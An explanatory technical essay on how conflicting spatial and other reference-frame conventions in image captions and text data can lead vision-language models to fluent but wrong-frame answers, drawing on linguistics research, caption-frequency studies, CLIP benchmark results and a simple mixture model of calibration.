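# Conflicting reference-frame conventions in training data and the confident errors they can cause

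## What is a reference-frame convention?

A reference-frame convention is a shared choice among several equally correct ways of saying where something is, which way it points or when it happens. People rarely state the choice, because in most conversations everyone has already made the same one. For example, a photograph shows a woman sitting at a table and facing the camera, with a cup beside her near the left edge of the picture. "The cup is on the left" is true if "left" means the viewer's left, but false if it means the woman's left, since the cup is by her right hand. The cup's position is the same in both readings, which differ only in their frame of reference, the origin and axes used to describe that position.

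The convention a speaker uses usually matters little, but sometimes it matters a lot. *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, a paper on a language of northern Australia, gives the example of two glasses, with wine in the one on the left and poison in the one on the right. Before drinking, a listener would want to know where the speaker was standing, because that can change which glass is on the left.

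Large language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, learn from writing and captioned pictures whose creators followed different conventions. A model trained on this mixture might learn to tell the conventions apart, or it might apply the most common one everywhere. According to one hypothesis, such mixtures cause models to give fluent, confident answers in the wrong frame, and the confidence grows with model size. There are other possible explanations, such as models being bad at geometry.

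### Whose left?

The usual classification of frames comes from linguistics. In *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, Levinson (1996) compared how languages describe position on the horizontal plane. (Gravity largely determines up and down for everyone.) He found three kinds of frame, which he called intrinsic, relative and absolute.

An intrinsic description uses the reference object's own frame, taking directions from the object's parts, as in "the driver's side" of a car. English speakers decide which side is the front mostly by function. The front of a television is the side people watch, and the front of a car is the side that normally leads when it moves. The description involves only the thing to be found and the reference object.

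A relative description depends on a viewpoint as well as the two objects it relates. In "the ball is to the left of the tree", the tree has no left of its own, and someone on the far side of it would say "right". The viewpoint is normally the speaker's, or the camera's in a photograph, and this is called the viewer's frame. The viewpoint can also be that of the listener or another person in the scene, which is called the addressee's frame.

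An absolute description uses fixed bearings such as north and south. Speakers of Tzeltal in the Mexican community of Tenejapa say "uphill" for roughly south and "downhill" for roughly north, even on flat ground and when picking out one of two cups on a table. Levinson guessed that perhaps a third of human languages have such a system.

Several of these descriptions can be true of the same picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene with a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is beyond the car from the camera's position, the woman faces the right edge of the picture, and the car faces the left edge. So the ball is behind the car in the viewer's frame, to the left of the car in the woman's frame, and to the right of the car in the car's own frame.

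One way to find out which frame a description uses is to move things and see whether it stays true. If the viewer walks around to the other side, only descriptions in the viewer's frame stop being true. If the reference object turns on the spot, only descriptions in the object's frame stop being true. If the whole arrangement turns together, as on a turntable, only descriptions in the object's frame stay true.

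Levinson also pointed out that people cannot freely convert one description into another. Suppose a bottle stands at the front of a chair, and this places it to the right of the chair from the viewer's position and also north of the chair. Someone who remembers only "the bottle is in front of the chair" cannot work out later whether it was on the right or the left, or north or south. Likewise, a reader who has only a caption, with no picture and no statement of the viewpoint, can't reconstruct the descriptions its writer left out.

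For Levinson, "left of the computer from my viewpoint" and "left of the computer from yours" have the same structure, and only the person differs. Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, treat these as different frames because young children handle their own left and right quite well but fail badly with someone else's. That is a good reason to test models on the addressee's frame separately too, since a system might handle only the camera's viewpoint.

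### Things with no front

A ball has no front, so placing something "in front of the ball" requires assigning the ball axes. Speakers take these axes from the viewer's body, but they transfer them to the ball in different ways. In *Turn around to have a look?*, Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015) follow Levinson in distinguishing translation, rotation and reflection.

A viewer looks across a table at a ball, with a coin lying between the two. Translation moves the viewer's axes onto the ball without turning them. The viewer's front points away across the table, so the ball's front is its far side, and the coin is behind the ball. Hausa, a West African language, works this way. Caron (1998) notes in *From body to space and time* that where an English speaker would say B is behind A, a Hausa speaker would rather say B is in front of A.

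Rotation turns the viewer's axes through 180 degrees when applying them to the ball, as though the ball were a person facing the viewer. The near side becomes the front, so the coin is in front of the ball. Left and right also swap, so something on the viewer's right is on the ball's left. Levinson gives Tamil as the example.

Reflection, the usual English pattern, reverses front and back but not left and right. The coin is in front of the ball, and the ball's left is on the same side as the viewer's left. Levinson compares this to drawing the viewer's axes on a sheet of acetate, flipping it over and laying it on the object, though he doubts this is the best analysis of English.

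| Position of the object | Reflected (English) | Rotated (Tamil) | Translated (Hausa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between viewer and ball | in front of the ball | in front of the ball | behind the ball |
| Beyond the ball | behind the ball | behind the ball | in front of the ball |
| Beside the ball, on the viewer's left | left of the ball | right of the ball | left of the ball |

The table shows only which convention speakers of each language tend to use. Beller and colleagues gave speakers of four languages a paper questionnaire with sketches seen from above, and asked them to describe one object's position relative to another from the viewpoint of an observer in the sketch. For reference objects with no front, about 64% of the American answers followed reflection and about 25% followed translation. Among Germans the figures were 80% and 9%. Speakers of Mandarin and Tongan leaned toward translation,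 at 42% and 55%. These percentages cover only the sketches for which the researchers could tell the patterns apart. Since the American answers were split, a collection of text entirely in American English could contain two opposite uses of "in front of", even without text translated from other languages.

### Signs, units, dates and "today"

Outside spatial language, the hidden choice often concerns a number or a symbol.

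- **Sign.** Lee and colleagues measure angles so that, seen from above, positive means counterclockwise. Compass bearings increase clockwise. Ninety degrees from north is therefore west under one rule and east under the other.
- **Units.** Thirty degrees is a hot day in Celsius and just below freezing in Fahrenheit.
- **Coordinate order.** The pair (48, 2) is a place in northern France if latitude comes first, and a patch of the Indian Ocean off Somalia if longitude does.
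- **Date format.** 03/04 is March 4 in the United States and 3 April in Britain.
- **"Today".** This is a deictic word, one whose reference depends on who speaks, where and when. In a letter that someone writes on Monday and someone else opens on Thursday, "today" could be either day until the reader decides whose clock counts.

Spatial frames carry over to time fairly directly. *Moving Forward in Space and Time* works out which way "forward" points in each frame. A meeting that moves forward happens later if "forward" follows the arrow of time, and earlier if it means toward the meeting's own front, that is, toward what comes before it.

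### Other ways to get it wrong

A convention conflict needs separating from three other troubles that can produce the same wrong answer.

A plain factual error is a statement that is false under every convention in use. If the cup is on the floor behind the woman's chair, "the cup is on the table" is false no matter whose left and right we use.

Vagueness concerns where a region ends once the frame is fixed. A cup somewhat ahead of the woman and somewhat to her left might count as "in front of her", "on her left" or both. Lee and colleagues accept any position within 90 degrees either side of the exact direction. That rule is generous, and someone could argue for a narrower one without disagreeing about whose left is meant.

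Lack of skill is harder to tell apart from a convention conflict. Shusterman and Li taught four-year-olds two invented words, "ziv" and "kern", for the two sides of the body. With clear instructions, the children quickly learned the words for their own sides and could even pick out the toy to the "kern" of a stuffed animal, using their own axes. They could not learn the words for the two sides of a doll. In another task, the children watched an experimenter hide a coin in one of the doll's two pockets, then closed their eyes while the doll was turned around. They did no better than chance at finding the coin, which means they could not keep track of the doll's sides. This task requires no word for left or right, so a misunderstanding about conventions can't explain the failure.

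The natural way to check whether a model's error comes from the convention or from a lack of skill is to supply a cue, meaning anything in the input that shows which convention applies. Grammar can be a cue. Levinson notes that "at the chair's left" refers to the chair's own left side, while "to the left of the chair" is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues use more explicit cues, asking the same question first with no viewpoint, then "from the camera's viewpoint", and then from a woman's and a car's. If a model errs only when the cue is missing, the convention is probably the problem, but if it still errs after the question names the frame, it probably lacks the skill to answer.

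I'd expect the two to mix in practice.

 

Using the viewer's frame requires no mental rotation, so a system that rotates scenes poorly will do best by defaulting to it. From the outside, this looks like a preference. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to find the plant to the right of a sofa that faces the viewer. A model that defaults to the viewer's right picks the wrong plant. They attribute the error to too little training on both reference frames and object orientation.

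### When conventions agree

If the camera is behind the woman at the table, her left and the viewer's left are the same side, so "the cup is on the left" is either true in both frames or false in both. For a cup directly beside her, the two frames agree whenever she faces more away from the camera than toward it, and they give opposite answers when she faces more toward it. A conflict item is a test item on which two conventions give different answers. Only conflict items can show which of the two conventions someone is using.

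Such items can be rarer than they seem. Beller and colleagues had six sketches with a frontless reference object in the observer's view. Four of them could be used to identify translation and four to identify rotation, but only two to identify reflection. As the table above shows, reflection agrees with rotation about front and back and with translation about left and right, so its answer differs from both only when an object is placed diagonally.

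When two conventions give the same answers throughout the training data, the model's training performance can't show which one it has learned. A model that has seen people only from behind could have learned that "left" means the viewer's left or that it means the person's left, and its training answers would be correct either way. If it then uses the viewer's left for a woman facing the camera, when the questioner meant her own left, it has misgeneralized, meaning that it has competently applied a learned pattern where a different one was intended.

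In the best-known illustration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Throughout training, getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

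That last result is encouraging, but a game has an advantage over a caption because the reward always shows which rule was right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reward-trained agents to any kind of learning, and does not require the system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues are more careful about supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with answers attached. They see a similar problem there, but say it is hard to tell a failure of ability from the competent pursuit of the wrong pattern.

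### Confidence and calibration

Confidence can mean the probability a model gives its answer, or how often it repeats that answer when sampled again. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is enough. For an open question, they sample many replies, group those with the same meaning and take the share of the largest group. What a model writes about its own certainty is a separate measurement, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) classifies it that way.

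Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *DiCal* (2026) expresses perfect calibration as Pr(Y = ŷ | P̂ = β) = β, where ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the model's confidence. For example, when a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct.

Suppose someone shows a model 100 photographs of a person with a cup and asks each time whether the cup is on the left, always meaning the person's own left. In 90 of them the person faces away from the camera, so the person's left is also the viewer's left. In the other 10, the conflict items, the person faces the camera and the two are reversed. The model always answers in the viewer's frame and gives each answer a probability of 90%. It gets the 90 right and the 10 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, even though it was 90%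 confident and never right on the conflict items. With 50 photographs of each kind, the same model would score 50% and look badly overconfident. Calibration depends on the set of questions, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress, and a set with few conflict items can make a model look much better than it is on those items.

The example also assumes that the questioner had a particular left in mind. Often no cue shows which one. If 70% of questioners would mean the viewer's left and 30% the person's own, a calibrated model should give about 70% probability to the answer based on the viewer's left. A model that gives it 99% is overconfident, even though its answer will usually be right.

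## Do training corpora say which convention they follow?

Training corpora mostly don't indicate which convention they follow. The captions that vision-language models learn from rarely mention left and right, and those that do seldom indicate whose left the writer meant. One team has counted how often each frame occurs, but only in 616 captions, so the frequencies are still close to unknown.

Three faults in the data could keep a model from learning left and right. In the photograph of the woman facing the camera, the cup is by her right hand. A caption such as "lunch in the garden" omits the cup's position, and if most captions are like this, the model sees few examples of left and right. The caption "the cup is on the left" is ambiguous because it is true from the viewer's perspective but false from hers, and only this fault is a conflict of conventions. The caption "the cup is on her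 own left" is wrong because the cup is on her right.

Searching captions for words can only show how rare those words are. To find ambiguity, someone has to look at each picture and work out which description would be correct in each frame. To find wrong labels, the checker also has to know which frame the writer meant. Otherwise, a caption that is correct in the woman's frame will look wrong.

### How rare the words are

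LAION-2B contains about two billion web images with English text, mostly the "alt text" that website authors attach to pictures. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched it for twelve spatial phrases. Together these appeared in about 0.64% of captions, and in 0.22% after the researchers removed non-spatial uses. "Under" fell most, from 0.27% to about 0.01%, because of phrases like "under $25". "To the left of" and "to the right of" each appeared in 0.0005% of captions, or roughly ten thousand.

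Captions by paid annotators use "left" and "right" a little more often. In COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with such captions, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, found "left" in 0.16% of captions and "right" in 0.47%. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, gave a lower figure of about one caption in 500 with either word. "Right" was more than twice as common as "left" in all four image collections that Chatterjee and colleagues examined, probably because it has other meanings, as in "right now". Even these small figures therefore probably overstate how often captions give a position.

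Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, extended the search to the training data of two VLMs that answer in text, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. They searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", then checked 100 hits per corpus by hand to estimate what share of each corpus used these terms to describe something visible in the picture. The share was 0.1% for LAION, 3.7% for COCO, 4.7% for LLaVA-1.5's data and 2.2% for Molmo's. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. "Left" and "right" are rare in COCO, so most of its 3.7% must come from "on top of" and "under", which depend much less on a viewpoint.

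### Why people leave the viewpoint out

Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave out what seems obvious or beside the point. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed and no more.

Someone captioning a picture of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" would also be true, but it adds a detail nobody asked for and makes the arrangement seem important. It also requires the writer to choose between the viewer's perspective and the dog's, with no reason to prefer either. "Next to" avoids that choice. If this explanation is right, "left" is rare partly because it is ambiguous, so its rarity and ambiguity are hard to separate.

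The same reasoning probably explains why writers who do use "left" don't add "from the camera's position". They are looking at the picture and assume the reader is too.

Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mention positions more often when asked to. They had crowd workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 of the 100 captions contained spatial language. The count was 17 with the instructions behind LLaVA-1.5's data, which request the relative positions of objects, and 21 with Molmo's, which also request positions. It was 14 with the researchers' own instructions, which asked for position, number, negation and time together. In a further test using COCO's instructions with a 50-word minimum, 10 of 50 captions contained spatial language.

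With samples this small, the difference between 14 and 21 means little, but the overall pattern supports the idea that people can describe positions and normally choose not to. The study counted spatial wording without recording whose left each caption meant. Collecting more captions with "left" and "right" could therefore make the words more common but leave them just as ambiguous, or even give the ambiguity more influence on training. The researchers also didn't test whether the extra spatial captions would improve a model. Their follow-up training used counting examples, which raised LLaVA-1.5's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

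### Captions with two readings

Kamath and colleagues (2023) found that the spatial phrases that do occur in LAION are often hard to use because they are ambiguous. "Left" may mean the viewer's left or the photographed person's left. "In front of" may mean nearer to the camera, or ahead of someone who is facing another way. They concluded that the text follows "no single convention" because it comes from all over the web.

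Some of their examples have other problems. A photographer describes star trails curving above and below the celestial equator, but the picture doesn't show where that line is. The caption of a meme repeats its printed joke about a bus that is supposedly "right behind you", but there is no bus in the image. A stock photograph of sewing materials has the words "Directly above and copy space", and it is unclear what is above what. The study shows that ambiguous captions exist, but the researchers did not estimate how many captions have each problem.

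The count of frames comes from *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022). Annotators saw two COCO photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. They completed a caption about the two objects by choosing a relation from a fixed list, so that the caption was true of one photograph and false of the other. The researchers then worked out which frame made each true caption about left or right true.

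| | Captions | Viewer's frame only | Object's frame only | True in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 616 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Captions that mention a person | 198 | 78% | 16% | 6% |

The viewer's frame is nearly eight times as common as the object's frame. The object's frame is noticeably more common in captions that mention a person than in those that don't, where its share is 9%, and the difference is statistically significant. A learner could in principle use the mention of a person as a weak cue to which frame a caption follows.

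These shares may understate how willing people are to use the object's frame. Captions about an object with no front, such as a vase, can be true only in the viewer's frame. Among captions where the writer could choose either frame, the share using the object's frame would be higher than 11%. The annotators were also a narrow group, all with university degrees and 91% of them native English speakers, and they picked phrases from a list. Web captions could have quite different proportions.

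### What the annotation rules specify

Researchers can make a dataset's convention clear by choosing one reference frame before they build it. Some have done so, but they do not always state the rule where users of the data would look for it.

For instance, many tests of left and right derive from a dataset that never specified a viewpoint for those words. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers describe parts of about 108,000 photographs in their own words. Other workers turned the descriptions into relationships, so that "woman in shorts is standing behind the man" became *behind(woman, man)*. Three workers then voted on whether each annotation was factually correct, and two votes were enough to keep it. Neither step specified a viewpoint, so a voter could approve "left of the man" using either the viewer's left or the man's.

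The fixed viewpoint came later, when Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, cleaned up the Visual Genome relationships to generate questions from them. They also added positional relations, such as one object being to the left of another, for pairs where they could safely determine them. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, used the result to build a benchmark called VG-Relation. Each item is a picture with a true caption and a false one that swaps the two objects. "Left" and "right" account for 15,482 of the 23,937 items, 7,741 each. People writing freely would be unlikely to produce an exact tie, so the labels almost certainly come from the objects' positions in the picture, which means they use the viewer's frame.

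Hoehing and colleagues also treat the benchmark as consistently in the viewer's frame, because its captions come from scene graphs, which record the objects in each picture and the relationships between them. They are probably right about the frame, but a scene graph doesn't guarantee it. Visual Genome has scene graphs too, and its workers were free to use either frame.

Liu and colleagues instead told the annotators who checked captions to mark a statement true if it held in either frame. One of their pictures shows a potted plant that is to the left of a bench from the viewer's position but at the bench's own right side. The caption "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" is labeled "true". The same caption with "left" would also be labeled "true" under this rule.

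The researchers point out that the rule is well defined, and a model that can work out both frames could get every item right. They argue that enforcing one frame would have been difficult and made the language unnatural. But a "true" label does not indicate which frame made the caption true, and a model that knew only the viewer's frame would still get about 89% of the true left-right captions right. When the researchers added frame labels and trained a small VLM called ViLT to predict them, it did poorly. This training still raised its later accuracy on left-right items from 54.2% to 59.2%, so frame labels can apparently help even when a model predicts them badly.

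| Dataset | Origin of "left" and "right" | Whose left |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | text from web pages | mixed, rarely stated |
| Visual Genome | workers' own descriptions | no viewpoint fixed when extracting or checking relationships |
| GQA and VG-Relation | objects' places in the picture | the viewer's |
| What'sUp, the 2023 benchmark by Kamath and colleagues | researchers' own photographs | the viewer's |
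| Visual Spatial Reasoning | annotators choosing from a list | either one counts as true |

A few datasets state the frame in the text. *FoREST* (2025), a test of how language models handle frames of reference, pairs the ambiguous sentence "A cat is to the right of a dog" with a version that adds "from the dog's perspective". Chen and colleagues use two-part answers, with one part describing the picture and the other taking the viewpoint of a person in it.

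An answer can name its reference frame and still be wrong. In one example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a man faces the observer and a woman is to the right of him in the picture. One printed answer places her "to his right" from his perspective, but since he is facing the observer, she should be on his left.

### Machine-written captions

The quickest way to get more captions with spatial words is to have a model write them. Chatterjee and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to write new captions for about six million images, with a prompt that asked for spatial relationships and suggested words such as "left/right" and "front/behind". The share of COCO captions containing "left" rose from 0.16% to 26.8%. The prompt did not mention a viewpoint, so the model had no instruction about whose left and right to use.

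Many of the new sentences were also false. People who checked one randomly chosen sentence per caption judged about two thirds correct. An automatic check rated 83.6% of spatial statements correct, but it used LLaVA-1.5 to grade its own captions, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The captions were still useful. After training on fewer than 15,000 images, half the time with the new captions and half with ordinary ones, the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 improved from 30% to 36% on a test of whether it places objects as the prompt requests.

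Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which came from GPT-4. Many of the spatial phrases they rejected were false, including some uses of "left of" where "right of" was correct. Such a label is wrong under any convention in ordinary English use if the reference object has no front. But if the reference object is a person facing the camera, the label might be correct in that person's frame, and a checker who considers only the viewer's left would still reject it.

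Liu and colleagues examined 100 captions on which annotators disagreed and attributed about 30 of the disagreements to mistakes. The other captions were ambiguous, some because they used vague words such as "near" and others because reference frames conflicted. The researchers then dropped captions with too little agreement, about 14% of the total. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it removes some of the cases where people's conventions differ.

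Newer methods check for agreement between models. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a phrase picks out one target in a picture by having three VLMs locate it independently, and keeps the phrase only if their boxes largely overlap. This should catch phrases that, as a given model interprets them, fit two objects equally well. It would miss a conflict of conventions if all three models interpreted "left" as the viewer's left, because they would choose the same object whatever the writer had meant.

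### Left and right at chance

CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, shows what training on such captions can lead to. Its training is contrastive, which means it learns to match each picture in a batch with its own caption more strongly than with the other captions. OpenCLIP is a family of openly available models of this kind.

Hoehing and colleagues give three reasons why this fails to teach left and right. First, few captions contain the words. Second, the task seldom requires them. A model can match "a tiger on the left side" to its picture by finding the only tiger in the batch, and would need the word "left" only if another picture had a tiger on the right. Third, annotators may describe the scene from the viewpoint of a person or object in it ("my left versus your left"), and nobody can detect this in a large dataset without checking pictures by hand.

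The researchers compared four OpenCLIP models on VG-Relation, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming the object in a photograph, rose from 62.9% for the weakest model to 78.0% for the strongest, but their left-right accuracy was 50.5% and 50.0%, respectively.

Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale with 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in model size, training set size (from 80 million to 2 billion pairs) and number of examples seen in training. As computation increased, the loss, a measure of error, fell steeply on ImageNet but did not fall on photographs of one household object on, under, left of or right of another. All five model types in the comparison scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

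Mixed conventions are a poor explanation for scores this close to chance. If web captions resembled those that Liu and colleagues counted, captions using the viewer's frame would outnumber those using the object's by almost eight to one, and a model that learned anything from them should do well on a test in the viewer's frame. The two conventions would cancel out only if they were almost equally common. A simpler explanation is that spatial words are rare and the training batches make them unnecessary.

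Attempts to repair CLIP suggest the same thing, though not conclusively. Hoehing and colleagues generated pictures of 867 kinds of object and pasted pairs of them onto backgrounds. Each pair appeared in two images with the positions swapped, for instance "a car to the left of a policeman" and "a policeman to the left of a car", and both images went into the same training batch. The captions always used the picture's left and right, even when an object, such as the policeman, had a left and right of its own. Accuracy on VG-Relation rose from 49% to 57% for "left of" and 56% for "right of". The similarity between CLIP's internal representations of sentences that differed only in "left" and "right" fell from 0.99 to 0.59, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

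Kamath and colleagues (2023) had less success with several other kinds of extra training:

| Training data added to CLIP | Whose left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million LAION captions with spatial phrases | mixed | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| The same, plus false captions with the phrase reversed | mixed | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| 300,000 examples, including spatial captions derived from COCO and GQA | the viewer's | 41.8% | 50.0% |

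These figures are averages over three benchmarks, where guessing gives 41.7%. The data with a fixed viewpoint helped and the web captions did not, which is consistent with mixed conventions being the problem, but other differences could also explain it. The helpful data came from the same sources as two of the benchmarks, and on the third, What'sUp, accuracy fell from 31.0% to 26.7%. The web captions also had the other defects described earlier, including phrases that did not refer to anything visible. Hoehing and colleagues made "left" and "right" common, fixed the viewpoint and put opposite arrangements in the same batch, all at the same time, so their results do not show which change caused the gain. An experiment that changed only the viewpoint of the labels would test the explanation more directly.

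In a small experiment, Kamath and colleagues (2023) replaced "behind" with "in the background" in their test captions, and the average accuracy of two CLIP models rose from 52% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute the gain to frequency, since "background" is in 0.84% of LAION captions, far more than "behind". But reduced ambiguity may also have helped, because "in the background" normally means farther from the camera, whereas "behind the chair" can mean the side with the backrest.

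### Newer models

Kamath and colleagues (2026) also gave the What'sUp photographs to VLMs that generate text, and several came close to the human score of 100%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 98.5%, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 98.3% and OpenAI's o1 97.6%. Size sometimes helped too. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6% with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion. The flat results for OpenCLIP therefore apply to contrastive training on web captions and do not show that larger models in general cannot learn left and right.

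The companies behind the best of these models do not publish their training data, so it is hard to tell what made the difference. They may have used more spatial captions, more consistent ones, or a training method that makes better use of the same text. The top scorers all date from 2024, and the test can now measure little further improvement.

What'sUp also grades every answer in the viewer's frame. Some of its pictures show an object beside an armchair, which has its own left and right. A model that scores 98% can apply the viewer's convention to such pictures, but it could get that score without ever having learned that another convention exists.

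## What does a model learn from data that follow two conventions?

In controlled experiments with plenty of examples of both conventions, a model usually learns both and uses each about as often as it appears in the training data. Training does not push the model toward the convention a particular user has in mind, because the training text seldom shows which one its writer was using. A cue in the input can solve this problem if the model has learned what the cue means and still follows it at the end of training.

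The experiments all date from 2026, but the largest model used has 14 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of what this kind of training does than of how the strongest current assistants behave.

### The mixture model

Let x be the input, such as a picture with a question, let y be an answer and let c be a convention. A model that has learned several conventions gives an answer the probability

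P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) P(y | x, c), summed over all conventions c.

Here P(c | x) is the probability that convention c applies, given everything in the input x, and P(y | x, c) is the probability of answer y under that convention. For the photograph of the woman and the cup, the sum has two terms, one for the viewer's frame and one for the woman's.

The two factors can go wrong separately. A model that is bad at geometry estimates P(y | x, c) poorly. Even with good geometry, a model that has no cue to which frame applies still has to divide P(c | x) between the two.

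Language models learn by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that for pictures like this one, the next word is "left" in 80% of captions and "right" in 20%, because 80% of writers use the viewer's frame. A model that gives "left" the probability q then has an average penalty of

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

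The average penalty is lowest, about 0.50, at q = 0.8. At q = 0.99 it is about 0.93, because the occasional "right" then brings a very large penalty. So a model that commits to the common reading does worse in training than one that hedges. Each writer knew whose left they meant, but the penalty depends only on the word they wrote, and a model can't lower it by guessing an intention that the input doesn't reveal.

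In general, when training data give the same input different answers under two conventions, the loss is lowest if the model predicts the average of the two answer distributions, weighted by how much of the data follows each (Chen, 2026, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*). Reordering the data doesn't change this minimum, but stating the convention in the input does. Chen adds that this hedging is the right response when the input doesn't show which convention applies. It isn't caused by a lack of capacity, since a model with 7 billion parameters has ample room for both conventions.

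### A worked example

Suppose 80% of captions use the viewer's frame, and the model applies either frame correctly with probability s, its skill, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. On a conflict item, it can reach the viewer's answer by applying the viewer's frame correctly or the woman's frame incorrectly. The probability of the viewer's answer is therefore 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s).

| Skill s | Probability of the viewer's answer | Probability of the answer in the woman's frame |
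|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.206 |

For a user who meant the woman's left, the chance of getting the answer they wanted falls from 0.50 to 0.206, even though the model has become better at both frames.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. Only 10 of the 100 photographs used earlier to explain calibration are conflict items, and across all 100 the average probability of the answer this user wants rises from 0.50 to about 0.91 as s goes from 0.50 to 0.99.

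The example partly supports the idea that models become more confident in the wrong frame as they improve. But however skilled the model is, the probability of the viewer's answer never exceeds 0.8, the share of captions that use the viewer's frame. If 80% of users also mean the viewer's left, a probability of 0.794 is close to perfectly calibrated. Something other than the mix of captions must explain why a model would give the viewer's answer a probability of 0.99.

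Greedy decoding can be such a reason. It always picks the most probable answer, so once s is even slightly above 0.5, the model gives the viewer's answer on every conflict item, which is wrong for a user who meant the woman's left. Asking again produces the same answer. The model therefore appears completely certain by one of the two measures of confidence, how often it repeats its answer, even though the underlying probability might be 0.51.

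Sampling at a low temperature has a milder version of this effect. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of one third, the power is 3, and a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985.

After that kind of sharpening, two very different models look alike. One has learned both frames and gives the viewer's answer a probability of 0.80 and the woman's 0.20. The other has learned only the viewer's frame and applies it with 99% accuracy, so it gives the viewer's answer a probability of about 0.99. Sharpening raises the first model's probability for the viewer's answer to 0.985, and its text then gives no sign that the woman's left was a possible answer. A cue to use the woman's frame would distinguish the two models, because only the first would change its answer.

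### What a cue changes

A cue changes P(c | x). If the question includes "from the woman's own point of view" and the model therefore gives that convention a probability of 1, only one term of the sum remains. At s = 0.99, this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.206 to 0.99.

Weaker cues change the model's predictions less. Suppose a phrase like "her own left" appears in 60% of the captions that use the woman's frame and, through carelessness, in 1% of those that use the viewer's. Among captions with the phrase, the share using the woman's frame is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 94%. The model should then give the right answer a probability of about 0.93. The mention of a person, a weak cue in the captions that Liu and colleagues counted, is far less informative than such a phrase.

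In the same example, 91% of captions without the phrase use the viewer's frame, compared with 80% of all captions. A model that has learned to use the phrase as a cue should therefore be more confident in the viewer's frame when the phrase is missing. That inference is sensible for caption writers, but it's bad for users who don't realize they need to specify a frame.

The numbers depend on several assumptions, and some of them are probably wrong for real models:

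- **Equal skill in both frames.** If skill is 0.99 in the viewer's frame and 0.60 in the woman's, the viewer's answer gets a probability of 0.872, which is above the 0.8 limit. Some of the confidence then comes from poor geometry, and even a perfect cue brings the right answer only up to 0.60.
- **Skill unrelated to the choice of frame.** A model might fall back on the commoner frame when a picture is hard.
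- **Users who resemble caption writers.** If half of all users mean the woman's left, a probability of 0.794 for the viewer's answer is overconfident.
- **Enough data and training.** The model has to have learned both frames, and training has to have brought it near the minimum of the loss.

### Two correct ways to write an answer

The closest controlled experiment uses mathematics. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the AlloEgo-VLM team) randomly split a pool of competition problems with whole-number answers into two halves. One half had its answers written as numerals and the other had them spelled out as words. Both forms are correct, and no problem appears in both halves. A model given a new problem can't tell which form applies, much as a model given a new picture can't tell whose left a caption will use.

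The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and scored its answers to the same test problems twice, once against numerals and once against words. The sum of the two accuracies is the fraction of problems the model solved in either form. The accuracy for words divided by that sum is the share of solved problems it answered in words. On a benchmark that accepts only numerals, a change in this share would look like a change in ability.

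They then compared shuffling the halves together with training on all the numerals first and all the words afterwards. The arrangement changed the proportion of problems solved by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the noise, but the share of answers in words was 27 percentage points higher when the words came last. In a control where both halves used numerals, the share changed by half a percentage point.

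When the researchers stated the convention in the training prompts, arrangement moved the share by less than a tenth of a point, and the proportion solved stayed the same. In the mixture model, the prompt had made P(c | x) close to 0 or 1, so the order of the data no longer mattered. In the companion paper, Chen reports that a model with such a marker reached 87.5% of the ceiling for solving problems in whichever convention was requested.

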